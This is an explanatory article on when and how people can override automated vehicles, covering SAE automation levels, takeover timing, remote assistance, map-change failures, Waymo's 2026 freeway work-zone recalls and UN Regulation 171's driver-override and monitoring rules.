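# When a human should override an automated vehicle, and how that boundary is set

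## Who can intervene in an automated vehicle, and in what ways

A self-driving car may approach a freeway ramp that its stored map shows as open but that a road crew has closed for the night, with a sign that anyone looking through the windscreen can read. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six similar incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, when driverless Waymo taxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones.

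Automated vehicles are road vehicles whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Nearly every version still involves people, such as a driver in the front seat, a passenger in the back, an employee at a remote desk, or a police officer at a junction. An override is a human act that replaces or changes what the vehicle was about to do, whether or not the vehicle prompted it. Engineers, companies and regulators disagree about which of these people should be able to override the vehicle, when, and whether the vehicle may block the override. Most of them use terms from a single engineering standard, so this section covers that standard first.

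### The levels, by who watches and who acts

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It defines these levels in terms of the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Arguments about override mostly concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

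At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver constantly watches the road and corrects the system's errors. This is driver assistance, however capable the software looks. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions, including watching the road, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, so nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS).

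Who must respond when a part fails depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a document from the international standards body ISO that the retailer iTeh offers as a sample, gives examples. If a simple steering aid loses a camera, it displays a message and switches itself off, and the driver must steer immediately. If a Level 3 system loses a radar sensor, it displays a request for the person to take over and keeps driving at a lower speed for several seconds. If a Level 4 taxi in a city centre has a serious fault, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help.

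The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 has caused the most confusion, and SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer explanation of it among the main changes in that year's edition. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself when there is an empty shoulder, but a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help wherever it drives.

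The automation levels describe who is responsible for which parts of driving, not how well they do them. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The levels also apply to the feature in use rather than the whole car. The same car can be at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a freeway jam ten minutes later, and the same person must pay quite different amounts of attention in each case.

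The April 2021 edition of ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is the first and still the current one. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry from the German standards body, lists August 2023 as the start of work on a replacement and gives its committee-draft number. The standard is voluntary, but official bodies use it. The US National Transportation Safety Board relied on the 2021 definitions in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

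### What happens when the vehicle reaches its limit

An operational design domain is the set of conditions a maker designs a system for, including roads, speeds and weather. For a traffic-jam feature, it might be dense traffic on controlled-access freeways; for a robotaxi, it might be a defined part of one city. When the vehicle leaves its domain or has a fault, someone or something has to respond. At Level 3, that is the fallback user, who doesn't have to watch the road but must act when the vehicle alerts them.

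*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this kind of handover and describes the usual order of events. The vehicle is driving, and the person is perhaps watching a video. When the vehicle meets a situation outside its domain, it issues a takeover request (a sound, message, vibration or some combination) and may begin to slow down. The person puts the video aside, looks up, works out what is going on, and steers or brakes.

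Two intervals start with the request. The time budget is how long the vehicle has before it reaches the hazard or the limit of its ability. The takeover time is how long the person takes to resume control. Liang and colleagues measure it up to the first deliberate input, which researchers generally identify as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel. Others measure to an earlier point, such as when the hands return to the wheel, so published takeover times do not always cover the same interval.

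A car that travels at speed *v* and detects a hazard at distance *d* will reach it in *d/v* seconds if it does not slow down. At 25 metres per second (about 56 miles per hour), a car that detects a road closure from 150 metres away has six seconds. One large analysis that Liang and colleagues cite put the average takeover time across studies at 2.72 seconds, which would leave a typical driver a little over three seconds to deal with the closure. But the averages of individual studies in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the top of that range, the car would reach the closure almost 14 seconds before the driver took over.

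If a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The options range from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without human help. At Level 3, the fallback user decides whether stopping is necessary. If that person never responds, the car may, for example, stop in its lane. The standard classes this last resort as a function of the vehicle, separate from the driving system.

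This whole sequence depends on the vehicle detecting its own problem. The Phoenix taxis did not recognise the closures, so their software did not call for help. An error that the vehicle does not detect is a silent failure, and it triggers no takeover request.

### The people, and what each can do

The supervising driver of a Level 2 car sits at the wheel and can steer or brake at any moment. Test vehicles have a safety driver, a trained employee whose job is to watch and intervene. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, the company said it would keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

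A fallback user usually waits for the vehicle's request before taking over. One exception in the standard is a burst tyre, which makes the car handle so badly that the person can feel something is wrong and should take over without a prompt.

Under the standard, passengers are neither drivers nor fallback users, even if they notice a hazard. Elliot Slade had no role in the driving when he and his fiancée rode through a California work zone in May 2026. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he recalls seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up.

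A person at a remote desk works either as a remote assistant, who sends information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself, or as a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates directly. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also counts as a remote driver someone who only monitors the road from afar, ready for an immediate safety-critical intervention. Its definition of remote assistance excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical act, but can include giving the vehicle a revised goal or task. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes a definition from European Union rules that likewise forbids the "remote intervention operator" to drive.

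Some people who can intervene are outside the vehicle, such as a police officer directing traffic or a road worker with a stop sign. They usually have no way to contact its operator, but they may well have legal authority over the road it is on.

The most complete way these people can intervene is to take the controls and do the driving from then on. The slightest, at least on paper, is to answer a question. NTSB's preliminary findings describe a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who never touched the controls, replied "No" just before the car moved off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

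Proposing a path falls between those two. A remote assistant might mark a route around a parked lorry, which the vehicle then checks against its own sensors before it moves. A command, such as an officer's raised hand, differs from a proposal because the person giving it expects obedience. An order to stop is the narrowest command and requires the least of the person giving it, who needs to know only that the car should not continue. A passenger could give that order with a button, if the maker provides one. If a vehicle does not respond to signals at all, people at the scene have only cruder means. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage from November 2026 of a highway patrol officer swerving in front of a Waymo car to make it slow down.

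### What a boundary between human and machine has to settle

Any arrangement for sharing decisions between a person and a vehicle determines who starts the intervention, whose decision prevails in a conflict, and how much time the person gets, whether or not its designers state them explicitly.

Which errors a person can catch depends on whether the person or the vehicle initiates the intervention. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles and respond only to requests from the vehicle. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. They can help with a problem the car has detected, but they are poorly placed to spot one it has missed.

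When a person and an automated system disagree, the rules may let either one prevail. Waymo's driving system may use or reject the advice it receives. At Level 4, the standard also allows a maker to prevent a person in the car from taking over at all, because this may reduce crash risk. By contrast, the March 2022 version of the BSI definition gave a remote driver authority to overrule the automated system. The formal rule does not always show who made the decision in practice. In Austin, by Waymo's account of the system, the car was free to reject the assistant's answer. It went ahead after a wrong answer, so the assistant's "advice" was much like a decision.

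The other two are of little use without enough time. A rule that the driver always prevails does little for a driver who has one second to act. At Level 2 the standard guarantees no warning, and at Level 3 the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the driver to take over. A vehicle that has already stopped can wait longer, though it may hold up the traffic behind it. In remote assistance, most of the delay comes from the person looking and thinking, and only a small part comes from the network. Waymo gives a median one-way lag of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a question and its answer spend roughly a third to half a second in transit.

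There are four main views on where to set the boundary between human and vehicle control. The first is that a driver supervises throughout and can override the vehicle at any time. The second is that the vehicle drives itself and gives a driver advance warning to take over. The third is that the vehicle needs no driver, and people elsewhere only advise it. The fourth is that people at the scene can direct the vehicle.

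| View | Who starts the intervention | Whose decision prevails | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver supervises throughout (Level 2) | The driver, unprompted | The driver's | No guaranteed warning; the driver must act as soon as the error shows |
| The vehicle calls on a driver with warning (Level 3) | Usually the vehicle, by a takeover request | The vehicle's until the driver takes over, then the driver's | The time budget, at least several seconds |
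| The vehicle needs no driver and takes only advice (Level 4) | The vehicle, by a question to a remote assistant | The vehicle's; it may reject the advice | No fixed limit if the vehicle can stop safely and wait |
| People at the scene can direct the vehicle (any level, but most pressing at Level 4) | The officer or road worker | The person's, within that person's authority | However long the vehicle takes to reach the person or the hazard |

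More than one row can apply to the same vehicle. A robotaxi may treat input from its remote staff as advice and a traffic officer's signals as commands. One of the two recalls that Waymo issued in November 2026 was meant to improve its vehicles' response to officers' manual commands at intersections, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

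If the vehicle has not registered that the ramp is closed, a supervising driver who is watching the road can still read the sign and steer away. A fallback user might do the same after happening to look up from a video, but has no duty to watch the road and will get no request to take over. The remote assistant will not receive a question either. A worker, if one is at the ramp, could wave the car off, provided the car responds to the gesture.

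## How automated vehicles fail when the road differs from the map or the usual rule

A driverless taxi will pass a ramp-closure sign and enter a work zone only if its route includes the closed ramp and nothing its cameras and lasers detect on the approach makes it change the route. An employee with a list of closures could correct the stored information before the car sets off. If the car fails to perceive the closure or misjudges it, correcting the mistake in the moment may take somebody who is looking at the road.

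### What the stored map is for

Most driverless taxis carry a prior map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signals, kerbs and rules. Survey cars record the streets with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). People and software then label the recordings, marking lane edges, speed limits and which signal governs the left turn.

The car first uses the map to work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be several metres out, and an American freeway lane is only about 3.7 metres wide, so a satellite fix alone may put the car in the wrong lane. The software therefore measures the distance to nearby fixed objects, such as walls, kerbs and poles, and searches for the position where those measurements best match the shapes stored in the map. Wheel and motion sensors update the estimate between matches. A good system is accurate to about ten centimetres.

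Once the software has located the vehicle on its stored map, it can overlay the mapped lanes and signals on the scene. It can then search for a traffic light in one small part of the camera image and plan for a bend hidden by a lorry.

The software then compares the map with what the sensors detect. If the map shows a stop line where the cameras detect bare asphalt, one of them is wrong, and the software has to choose which to act on. No single rule covers every such conflict. The software relies on the sensors for anything that moves, such as a pedestrian, because the map can't include it. The map is often more reliable for lane lines covered by snow. Determining whether a lane is open is harder, because the map may correctly show the lane and the sensors may correctly detect orange cones beside it, but neither fact alone establishes that the lane is closed.

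A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a car might drive on after its detector flags a lane as closed. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the freeway lanes a car approaches is closed, and that the detector flags 95% of closed lanes and 0.5% of open ones. In 100,000 approaches, it would flag 95 of the 100 closed lanes and about 500 of the 99,900 open ones. Only 95 of those roughly 595 flagged lanes, or 16%, would be closed, even though the detector is pretty good.

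Whether the car should slow down at 16% depends on the costs. If *p* is the probability that the lane is closed, slowing is the better choice when

*p* × (cost of entering a closed lane) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of slowing for nothing)

At a 16% probability that the lane is closed, the car should slow down if entering a closed lane is more than about five times as bad as slowing needlessly. With people working on foot in the lane, it surely is. But software that assigns a high penalty to braking in fast traffic, or a low one to driving past cones, will make a different decision from the same images. A second independent flag would raise the probability to about 97%, but two images of the same cones taken half a second apart are not independent, because whatever caused a false detection in the first will probably cause one in the second. At 65 miles per hour, the car also travels 29 metres for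 every second it spends gathering more evidence.

### How software detects that a road has changed

Engineers call the search for mismatches between map and road "map change detection". John Lambert and James Hays built the first dataset for it in *Trust, but Verify* (2021), using thousands of hours of recordings from a fleet of automated cars over nine months in six North American cities. Their main difficulty was that real changes are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. They therefore created artificial ones by altering something on a correct map, such as a lane line or a pedestrian crossing, and pairing the altered map with a real recording of the street. Models trained on these examples could also detect real changes, which Lambert and Hays found a little surprising.

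More recent research aims to identify exactly what has changed. *ExelMap* (2024), by Lena Wild and colleagues, describes a method for finding the specific map element that is wrong, so that a fleet could correct only that element. They tested it on real changes to pedestrian crossings. *ArgoTweak* (2025), by Wild and two colleagues, addresses the shortage of training data. No public dataset had combined an outdated map, the corrected map and the matching sensor recordings, so researchers had been training models on artificial errors that did not much resemble real ones. *ArgoTweak* supplied more realistic outdated maps, and models trained on them performed better on real data.

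This research mostly concerns road markings, and Lambert and Hays concentrated on lane geometry and crossings. An overnight closure, however, usually leaves the painted lines in place. A car that compares stored lane lines with visible ones will find that they match, and its position estimate will still be excellent as it enters the work zone. Cones, a sign, or a lorry with a flashing arrow mark the closure instead. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) notes that software must interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' directions in context.

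Map updates can also arrive too late. A crew may close a lane at ten in the evening and reopen it at five in the morning. An update helps only if someone reports the closure, confirms it and sends it to the fleet before the next car arrives. A road agency's schedule of planned works solves part of this problem if the crew starts at the scheduled time and place.

### Four different failures

It is tempting to blame all such errors on "the map", but there are at least four kinds, and they need different fixes.

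The simplest failure comes from a stale map, which does not show a permanent change such as a junction that the city has turned into a roundabout. A map can also lack an important detail even though the road has not changed. Ordinary maps do not include temporary conditions, such as roadworks or a flood. Finally, the car may detect a hazard but give it too little weight relative to other factors and drive on.

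Real failures often combine map errors with errors in the car's software. Off the Kuff's *Another Waymo recall*, a blog post that quotes TechCrunch, counts six Waymo recalls up to June 2026, including one in 2024 over collisions with telephone poles. That recall followed a crash in Phoenix on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger was pulling over in an alley and hit a wooden pole at about 8 miles per hour. The poles in the alley stood at road level, with no kerb in front of them. According to Waymo's recall filing, the map did not include a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The software had detected the pole but given it a low "damage score", a rating of how much harm a collision with it would do. According to the filing, the collision depended on both errors, and Waymo corrected both across 672 vehicles.

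The map contributed to the telephone-pole crash, but it was not the only cause. A car with a better damage score should have avoided the pole even with the edge missing from the map.

The flooded-road recall is a purer case of a car ranking a hazard too low. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the road was in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the filing describes the defect as slowing but not stopping. The filing mentions no request to a remote assistant, and a car that already has a plan that looks cautious has no particular trigger for making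 one.

In other cases, the published facts don't make the cause as clear. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after minor crashes with gates, chains and similar obstacles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). Gates are partly a map problem, since a map may show a driveway but not that its gate is shut at night. But gaps in a map don't excuse a car for hitting something in plain view, and the US road safety regulator, which had been investigating 22 incidents, said several of them involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid.

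### When people follow a bad map

Human drivers have been following bad maps for much longer. In the standard study, *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Allen Lin and colleagues collected 158 detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices and apps, and read each one to see what part the technology had played. Missing data about road characteristics, called a missing map detail here, contributed to over 24% of the incidents. They recommended, among other things, that navigation apps take account of the weather when choosing a route. Waymo did something similar nine years later in response to the San Antonio flood.

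Lin and colleagues' figures can't show how often navigation apps lead people astray, or how often people correct them, because the figures come from news reports. Newspapers cover a car that ends up in a lake but not a driver who saw the barrier and turned around. The study does establish that a person with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and full legal authority over the car will sometimes follow a stored map into danger.

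Philip Paxson died in September 2022 while driving home in Hickory, North Carolina, when he went off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google in 2023. The lawsuit alleges that he was following Google Maps on a dark, rainy night, that there were no barriers or warning signs at the drop, and that a local resident had reported the missing bridge to Google two years before. If these allegations are true, the map was nine years out of date.

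Paxson could override the route at any moment, but he had no evidence that it was wrong. At the Phoenix ramps, by contrast, road crews had put up closure signs, so a driver who read them would have had information that the map lacked. An override is most useful when the evidence is visible and the machine has failed to use it. When the evidence is missing, the person and the machine are likely to make the same mistake, and the remedy is to correct the map or put up a barrier.

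### The freeway entries of April and May 2026

Waymo's filing for recall 26E035 covers two groups of incidents, and they look alike only from a distance.

The first group is the six Phoenix entries, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The filing describes the work zones as "pre-planned". A permanent map would not show these temporary closures, but a good schedule of closures could have, and Waymo's cars could then have avoided the ramps without having to recognise the signs. Instead, the cars had to rely on the signs and did not recognise them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what the filing calls "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

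The second group came a month later, on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that separated them from the open lane. According to the filing, which NHTSA published, the software wrongly put avoiding some other hazard first, did not recognise the work zone, or both. A car that does not recognise a work zone has underestimated *p* in the calculation above, while one that recognises the cones and crosses them anyway, perhaps to keep clear of something in the next lane, has misjudged how bad the possible outcomes are. The filing does not specify which explanation applies to which car, and a fix for one problem would do little for the other.

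No passenger could have corrected either error by taking the wheel. Waymo has said it designs its cars so that a person who gets into the driver's seat cannot override the system, according to the 2025 Los Angeles Times report.

The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles in the fleet that could drive on freeways without a human driver. That figure includes every car that ran the software, whether or not it failed. The thirteen entries can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the filing doesn't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which could be hundreds or many thousands.

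Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on a single day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers mostly misread closures one at a time and for their own reasons, but cars with identical software are apt to repeat the same mistake wherever they meet the same layout of signs and cones, until someone intervenes. If an operator learns of the first entry quickly, it can keep the rest of the fleet away with a single instruction. But when the failure is silent, the operator can't rely on the car to report it.

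In the first version of the filing, dated 17 June, Waymo promised a remedy consisting only of software improvements and what NHTSA records as "additional operational protocols". According to the much more specific version of 2 July, the new software was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in work zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones in advance and to allow "more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a freeway construction zone.

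Slowing down on suspicion alone is probably the best idea in the list. It lets the car act on a probability of 16% without first determining whether the lane is closed, and a car at 30 miles per hour has more than twice as long to react over the same distance as a car at 65. The extra remote assistance is harder to assess. The filing describes it as help for a car that has already entered the zone, so it might get the car out sooner but could not keep it from entering. If the failure is silent, someone must first notice that the car has entered.

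### Redrawing the boundary from the office

When an operator can't yet trust its cars to handle a situation, it can keep them away from it in three main ways. It can change the map, for instance by marking a stretch of road as unusable. It can change the routes so that cars take city streets. Or it can narrow the permitted conditions so that cars don't drive on certain roads in heavy rain.

These are human decisions that overrule the vehicle, although nobody would notice them from inside the car. An employee makes the decision hours or days ahead, for thousands of cars, without seeing the road. Nobody has to react in two seconds, and one change quickly protects the whole fleet. Waymo tightened its limits on flood-prone roads the same day it lost the car in San Antonio, using weather-related controls and map changes. The regulator, NHTSA, confirmed in its acknowledgement that every affected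 vehicle had the interim update by 20 April and that the permanent remedy was still in development.

This method helps least with problems that nobody knows about ahead of time. When Waymo brought back public freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, it said its cars might avoid the freeway "for reasons known ahead of time", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Even the flood limits, which could draw on weather forecasts, do not seem to have been enough by themselves. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

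A simple formula captures how the operator's precautions and the car's abilities combine. The expected number of entries is

(closures on the planned routes) × (share the operator fails to exclude) × (chance that a car enters one it meets)

Suppose a fleet's planned routes would lead it into 1,000 closures a month, the operator routes cars around 90% of them, and cars wrongly enter 1 in 50 of the rest. That makes 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02, or two wrong entries a month. The true number is probably higher, because the remaining 10% are closures that nobody scheduled, or that crews moved or set up early, and the software may well handle those worst.

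Waymo resumed some freeway operations on 25 June, a month before it reopened freeway rides to the public, and said its update included "advanced scene recognition" and routing changes, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The entries began again in the autumn.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries in the recall filings | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
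| 11 and 19 April | Six cars, past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information on closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars, between cones in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Narrowed the permitted conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars, into lanes that cones marked as closed | Suspended public freeway rides across the US |

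The last two rows come from Waymo's 19 November filing for recall 26E086. Waymo described the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, apparently the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents.

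The change of 6 November only moved the boundary. Waymo altered the conditions in which its cars could drive in order to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three cars drove into closed lanes. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report, gives the same sequence.

This could have happened in two obvious ways. The closure may have been missing from the information Waymo was using, or the new limits may have allowed cars onto roads where some risk of a closure remained. In both cases, the outcome then depended on the cars recognising a row of cones, which Waymo had reason to doubt they could do. Such limits reduce how often a car encounters a closure, but they don't improve its chance of recognising one. Only keeping the cars off freeways altogether could make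 up for their failure to recognise closed freeway lanes, and Waymo adopted that limit within days.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It issued the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. These happened on 5 and 6 November, according to the department's spokesperson, quoted in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The three cars near Burlingame are therefore separate from the three involved on 9 November, although some coverage makes them easy to confuse.

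The department seems to have been most concerned that the problem had recurred. It told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its fixes work, with evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A longer list of closures presumably would not meet that condition, which concerns what the cars can do when they reach such a scene.

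Waymo can fairly point to its overall record, and Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But an average over all driving is weak evidence about rare situations such as work zones, where people on foot are next to fast traffic. A run of work-zone entries without a collision is reassuring only up to a point, particularly when nobody outside the company knows how close the cars came to workers. Infobae reports that road workers' groups are worried because crews often rely on eye contact with drivers to prevent accidents, which is impossible with a driverless car.

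California's freeway ban did not apply to city streets, where Waymo operates more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). On the day of the ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes.

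## The view that a driver should supervise and be able to override at any time

According to the first of the four views, a driver should sit in the front seat for the whole trip, watch the road even when the car is driving well, and be able to override it at any time.

### The case for a supervising driver

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the American manual page for its most capable driver-assistance system, invites owners to override the system whenever they are "uncomfortable or uncertain about the system's intended course of action". It adds, "You are driving Model S at all times." Tesla expects drivers to intervene and does not count it as misuse.

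The bar for overriding is deliberately low. The driver can step in without knowing that the car is wrong or waiting for it to detect an error. This matters most with silent failures, which the car does not detect, because only the supervising driver is both responsible for looking for them and able to brake.

Holders of this view also argue that people understand context that the software lacks. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's technical rules for approving driver assistance systems, states that these systems cannot recognise every road condition and may not fully comply with traffic rules because the rules differ so much between countries. According to its introduction, "The driver's continued involvement in the driving task is deemed to compensate for this". Tesla lists construction zones and complex intersections among the places where a driver may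 need to step in.

The remaining argument is that supervision keeps the driver accountable. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the European Union to approve Tesla's system, and it insisted that "the driver remains responsible and must always remain in control". The European parts makers' association, CLEPA, supports Regulation 171 on the same understanding. BMW has taken the same route as Tesla, winning approval under the regulation for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

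The safety case for RDW's approval depends on both the software and the driver. The Next Web (2026) reports that the approval drew on 1.6 million kilometres of test data from EU roads, 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations over 18 months. RDW concluded that the system contributes positively to road safety if people use it correctly, which includes supervising it constantly.

### What the law requires

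The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined and the United States has not, starts from a similar premise. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 adds that drivers must always be able to carry out the manoeuvres required of them.

Read strictly, those articles might have ruled out a car that steers itself for long stretches. An amendment in force since 2016 settled the matter by offering two alternatives. A system that influences how a vehicle drives satisfies the treaty if it conforms to the UN's technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore doesn't demand an override in every case. (A further amendment, in force since 2022, lets countries treat an automated driving system as satisfying the requirement for a driver, subject to their domestic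 law. It does not help driver assistance, which by definition has a driver already.)

Regulation 171 requires that the driver be able to switch the system off at any time, and that the driver's input take priority over the system's for as long as an override lasts. The system must also be off each time the driver starts the car, regardless of the setting on the previous trip. These requirements apply to the manufacturer. The regulation sets no rules for drivers, although it repeatedly states that they are responsible.

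### How a driver takes back control

"Override" sounds like one act, but the consequences depend on which control the driver uses.

| Driver's act | Under UN Regulation 171 | In Tesla's system |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | The driver's braking prevails, and speed assistance stays off until the driver restarts it | The whole system disengages |
| Accelerates harder than the system | The driver's acceleration prevails, and speed assistance then resumes | The car speeds up with the system still on |
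| Turns the wheel | The driver's steering prevails, and the effort needed may not exceed 50 newtons | The whole system disengages |

A Tesla driver who presses the accelerator to hurry the car through a junction takes over only part of the driving and leaves the rest to the software. Tesla warns that the car may then fail to brake for obstacles or ignore road signs. It also warns that in the Dutch version of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the turn signal may not cancel a lane change already under way, so the driver has to use the wheel or another control.

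The steering threshold is a compromise. If it is very low, a pothole or the weight of a resting hand can end the steering assistance, perhaps without the driver noticing. If it is very high, the driver has to pull hard on the wheel to override the assistance, and may steer too far when it disengages.

The UN limit of 50 newtons is roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight. Applied at the rim of a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, it produces a torque of 50 × 0.19, or 9.5 newton metres. Manufacturers can choose a much lower force. Regulation 171 also allows a system to stay on while the driver makes small corrections, such as steering around a pothole.

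Some cars also use force on the steering wheel to check that the driver is present, which complicates the choice of an override threshold. When Tesla's cabin camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the screen displays a prompt to apply slight turning force to the wheel. A stronger turn disengages the system. The software therefore needs a lower threshold for detecting the driver and a higher one for handing over control, far enough apart that drivers don't keep triggering one when they mean the other.

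### How the car supervises the driver

An override is useless if nobody is watching the road, so Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver. The 2024 text sets maximum delays for speeds above 10 km/h.

If the driver's hands leave the wheel, the car must show a request to put them back within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is not looking away. If the hands stay off the wheel, it must add a sound or vibration within another 10 seconds. Within 10 seconds after that, it must begin its response to an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a safe stop. The whole sequence can take 25 to 30 seconds.

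The limits are tighter when the driver looks away from the road. The car must give a first warning within 5 seconds and a stronger one within 3 more. It must tell the driver to take direct control within 5 seconds of the stronger warning and begin its stopping procedure within 10 seconds of that warning, for a total of 18 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres before the first warning is due and 650 metres before it has to begin stopping.

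Tesla's version ends in much the same way, with a continuous chime, hazard lights and a complete stop. A driver who ignores several warnings also loses the system for the rest of the trip. This counts as a "strikeout", and after five strikeouts Tesla suspends the system for a week. Tesla removes each strikeout after three and a half days without another.

Driver monitoring systems measure where the driver's eyes and hands are, which only imperfectly indicates attention. Under the UN rules, a glance back at the road can count as renewed attention if it lasts long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds, but manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who keep looking away. According to the regulation, monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere, and better driver assistance may make this problem worse because drivers who rarely see an error come to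 trust the car and supervise it less.

### Taking turns or steering together

Tesla's steering override is a form of traded control, in which either the driver or the automation steers at a given time. The main alternative is haptic shared control, in which both act on the wheel together and the driver feels the automation's intentions as a gentle pull. A simple equation covers both:

torque on the steering = driver's torque + *a* × automation's torque

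Under haptic shared control, *a* stays above zero, so the automation keeps pulling and a driver who disagrees has to pull harder. Under traded control, *a* drops to zero once the driver's torque passes the threshold, and the driver then steers alone until the automation resumes steering.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, using a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel, overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road. The simulator held the car at 50 km/h and the participants had no working pedals, so they could only steer. After one manual drive, each did four drives in each automated mode, in random order.

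In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider. It would hit the motorcycle unless the participant intervened. In the traded mode, the driver gained full control by applying a torque of 0.2 newton metres. On a 38-centimetre wheel, that is about 1 newton at the rim, or about a fiftieth of the UN ceiling. The automation began to return once the driver's torque had stayed below 0.2 newton metres for a second.

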